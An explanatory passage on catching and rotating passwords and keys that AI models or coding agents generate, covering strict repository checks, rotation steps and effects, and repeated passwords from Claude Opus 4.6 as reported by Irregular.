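An automatic check can stop made-up secrets before they reach a shared repository. A strict check would reject any fixed value for a setting with a name like "password" or "secret_key" and accept only a reference to a value stored elsewhere. It would catch both `supersecretkey` and `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB` because it doesn't depend on how random a value looks. However, it would raise false alarms on harmless test data, and it would miss a secret with an unusual name or one that an agent typed directly into a cloud service's settings.

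Irregular advises security teams to look for secrets already in use that a model may have generated, and to rotate them. To rotate a secret, the owner creates a new one, switches every program that needs it and then disables the old one. Deleting a password from the latest version of the code isn't enough, because the repository's history still contains it.

The effect of replacing a secret depends on what the secret does. Replacing the key that signs login tokens logs everyone out, including anyone using a forged token. Replacing an encryption key requires re-encrypting the stored data and doesn't protect copies an attacker has already taken.

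The replacement also has to come from a proper random generator. Judging by the repeats in Irregular's list, someone who tried to replace a password from Claude Opus 4.6 by using the same prompt again would get the same password about one time in eight.
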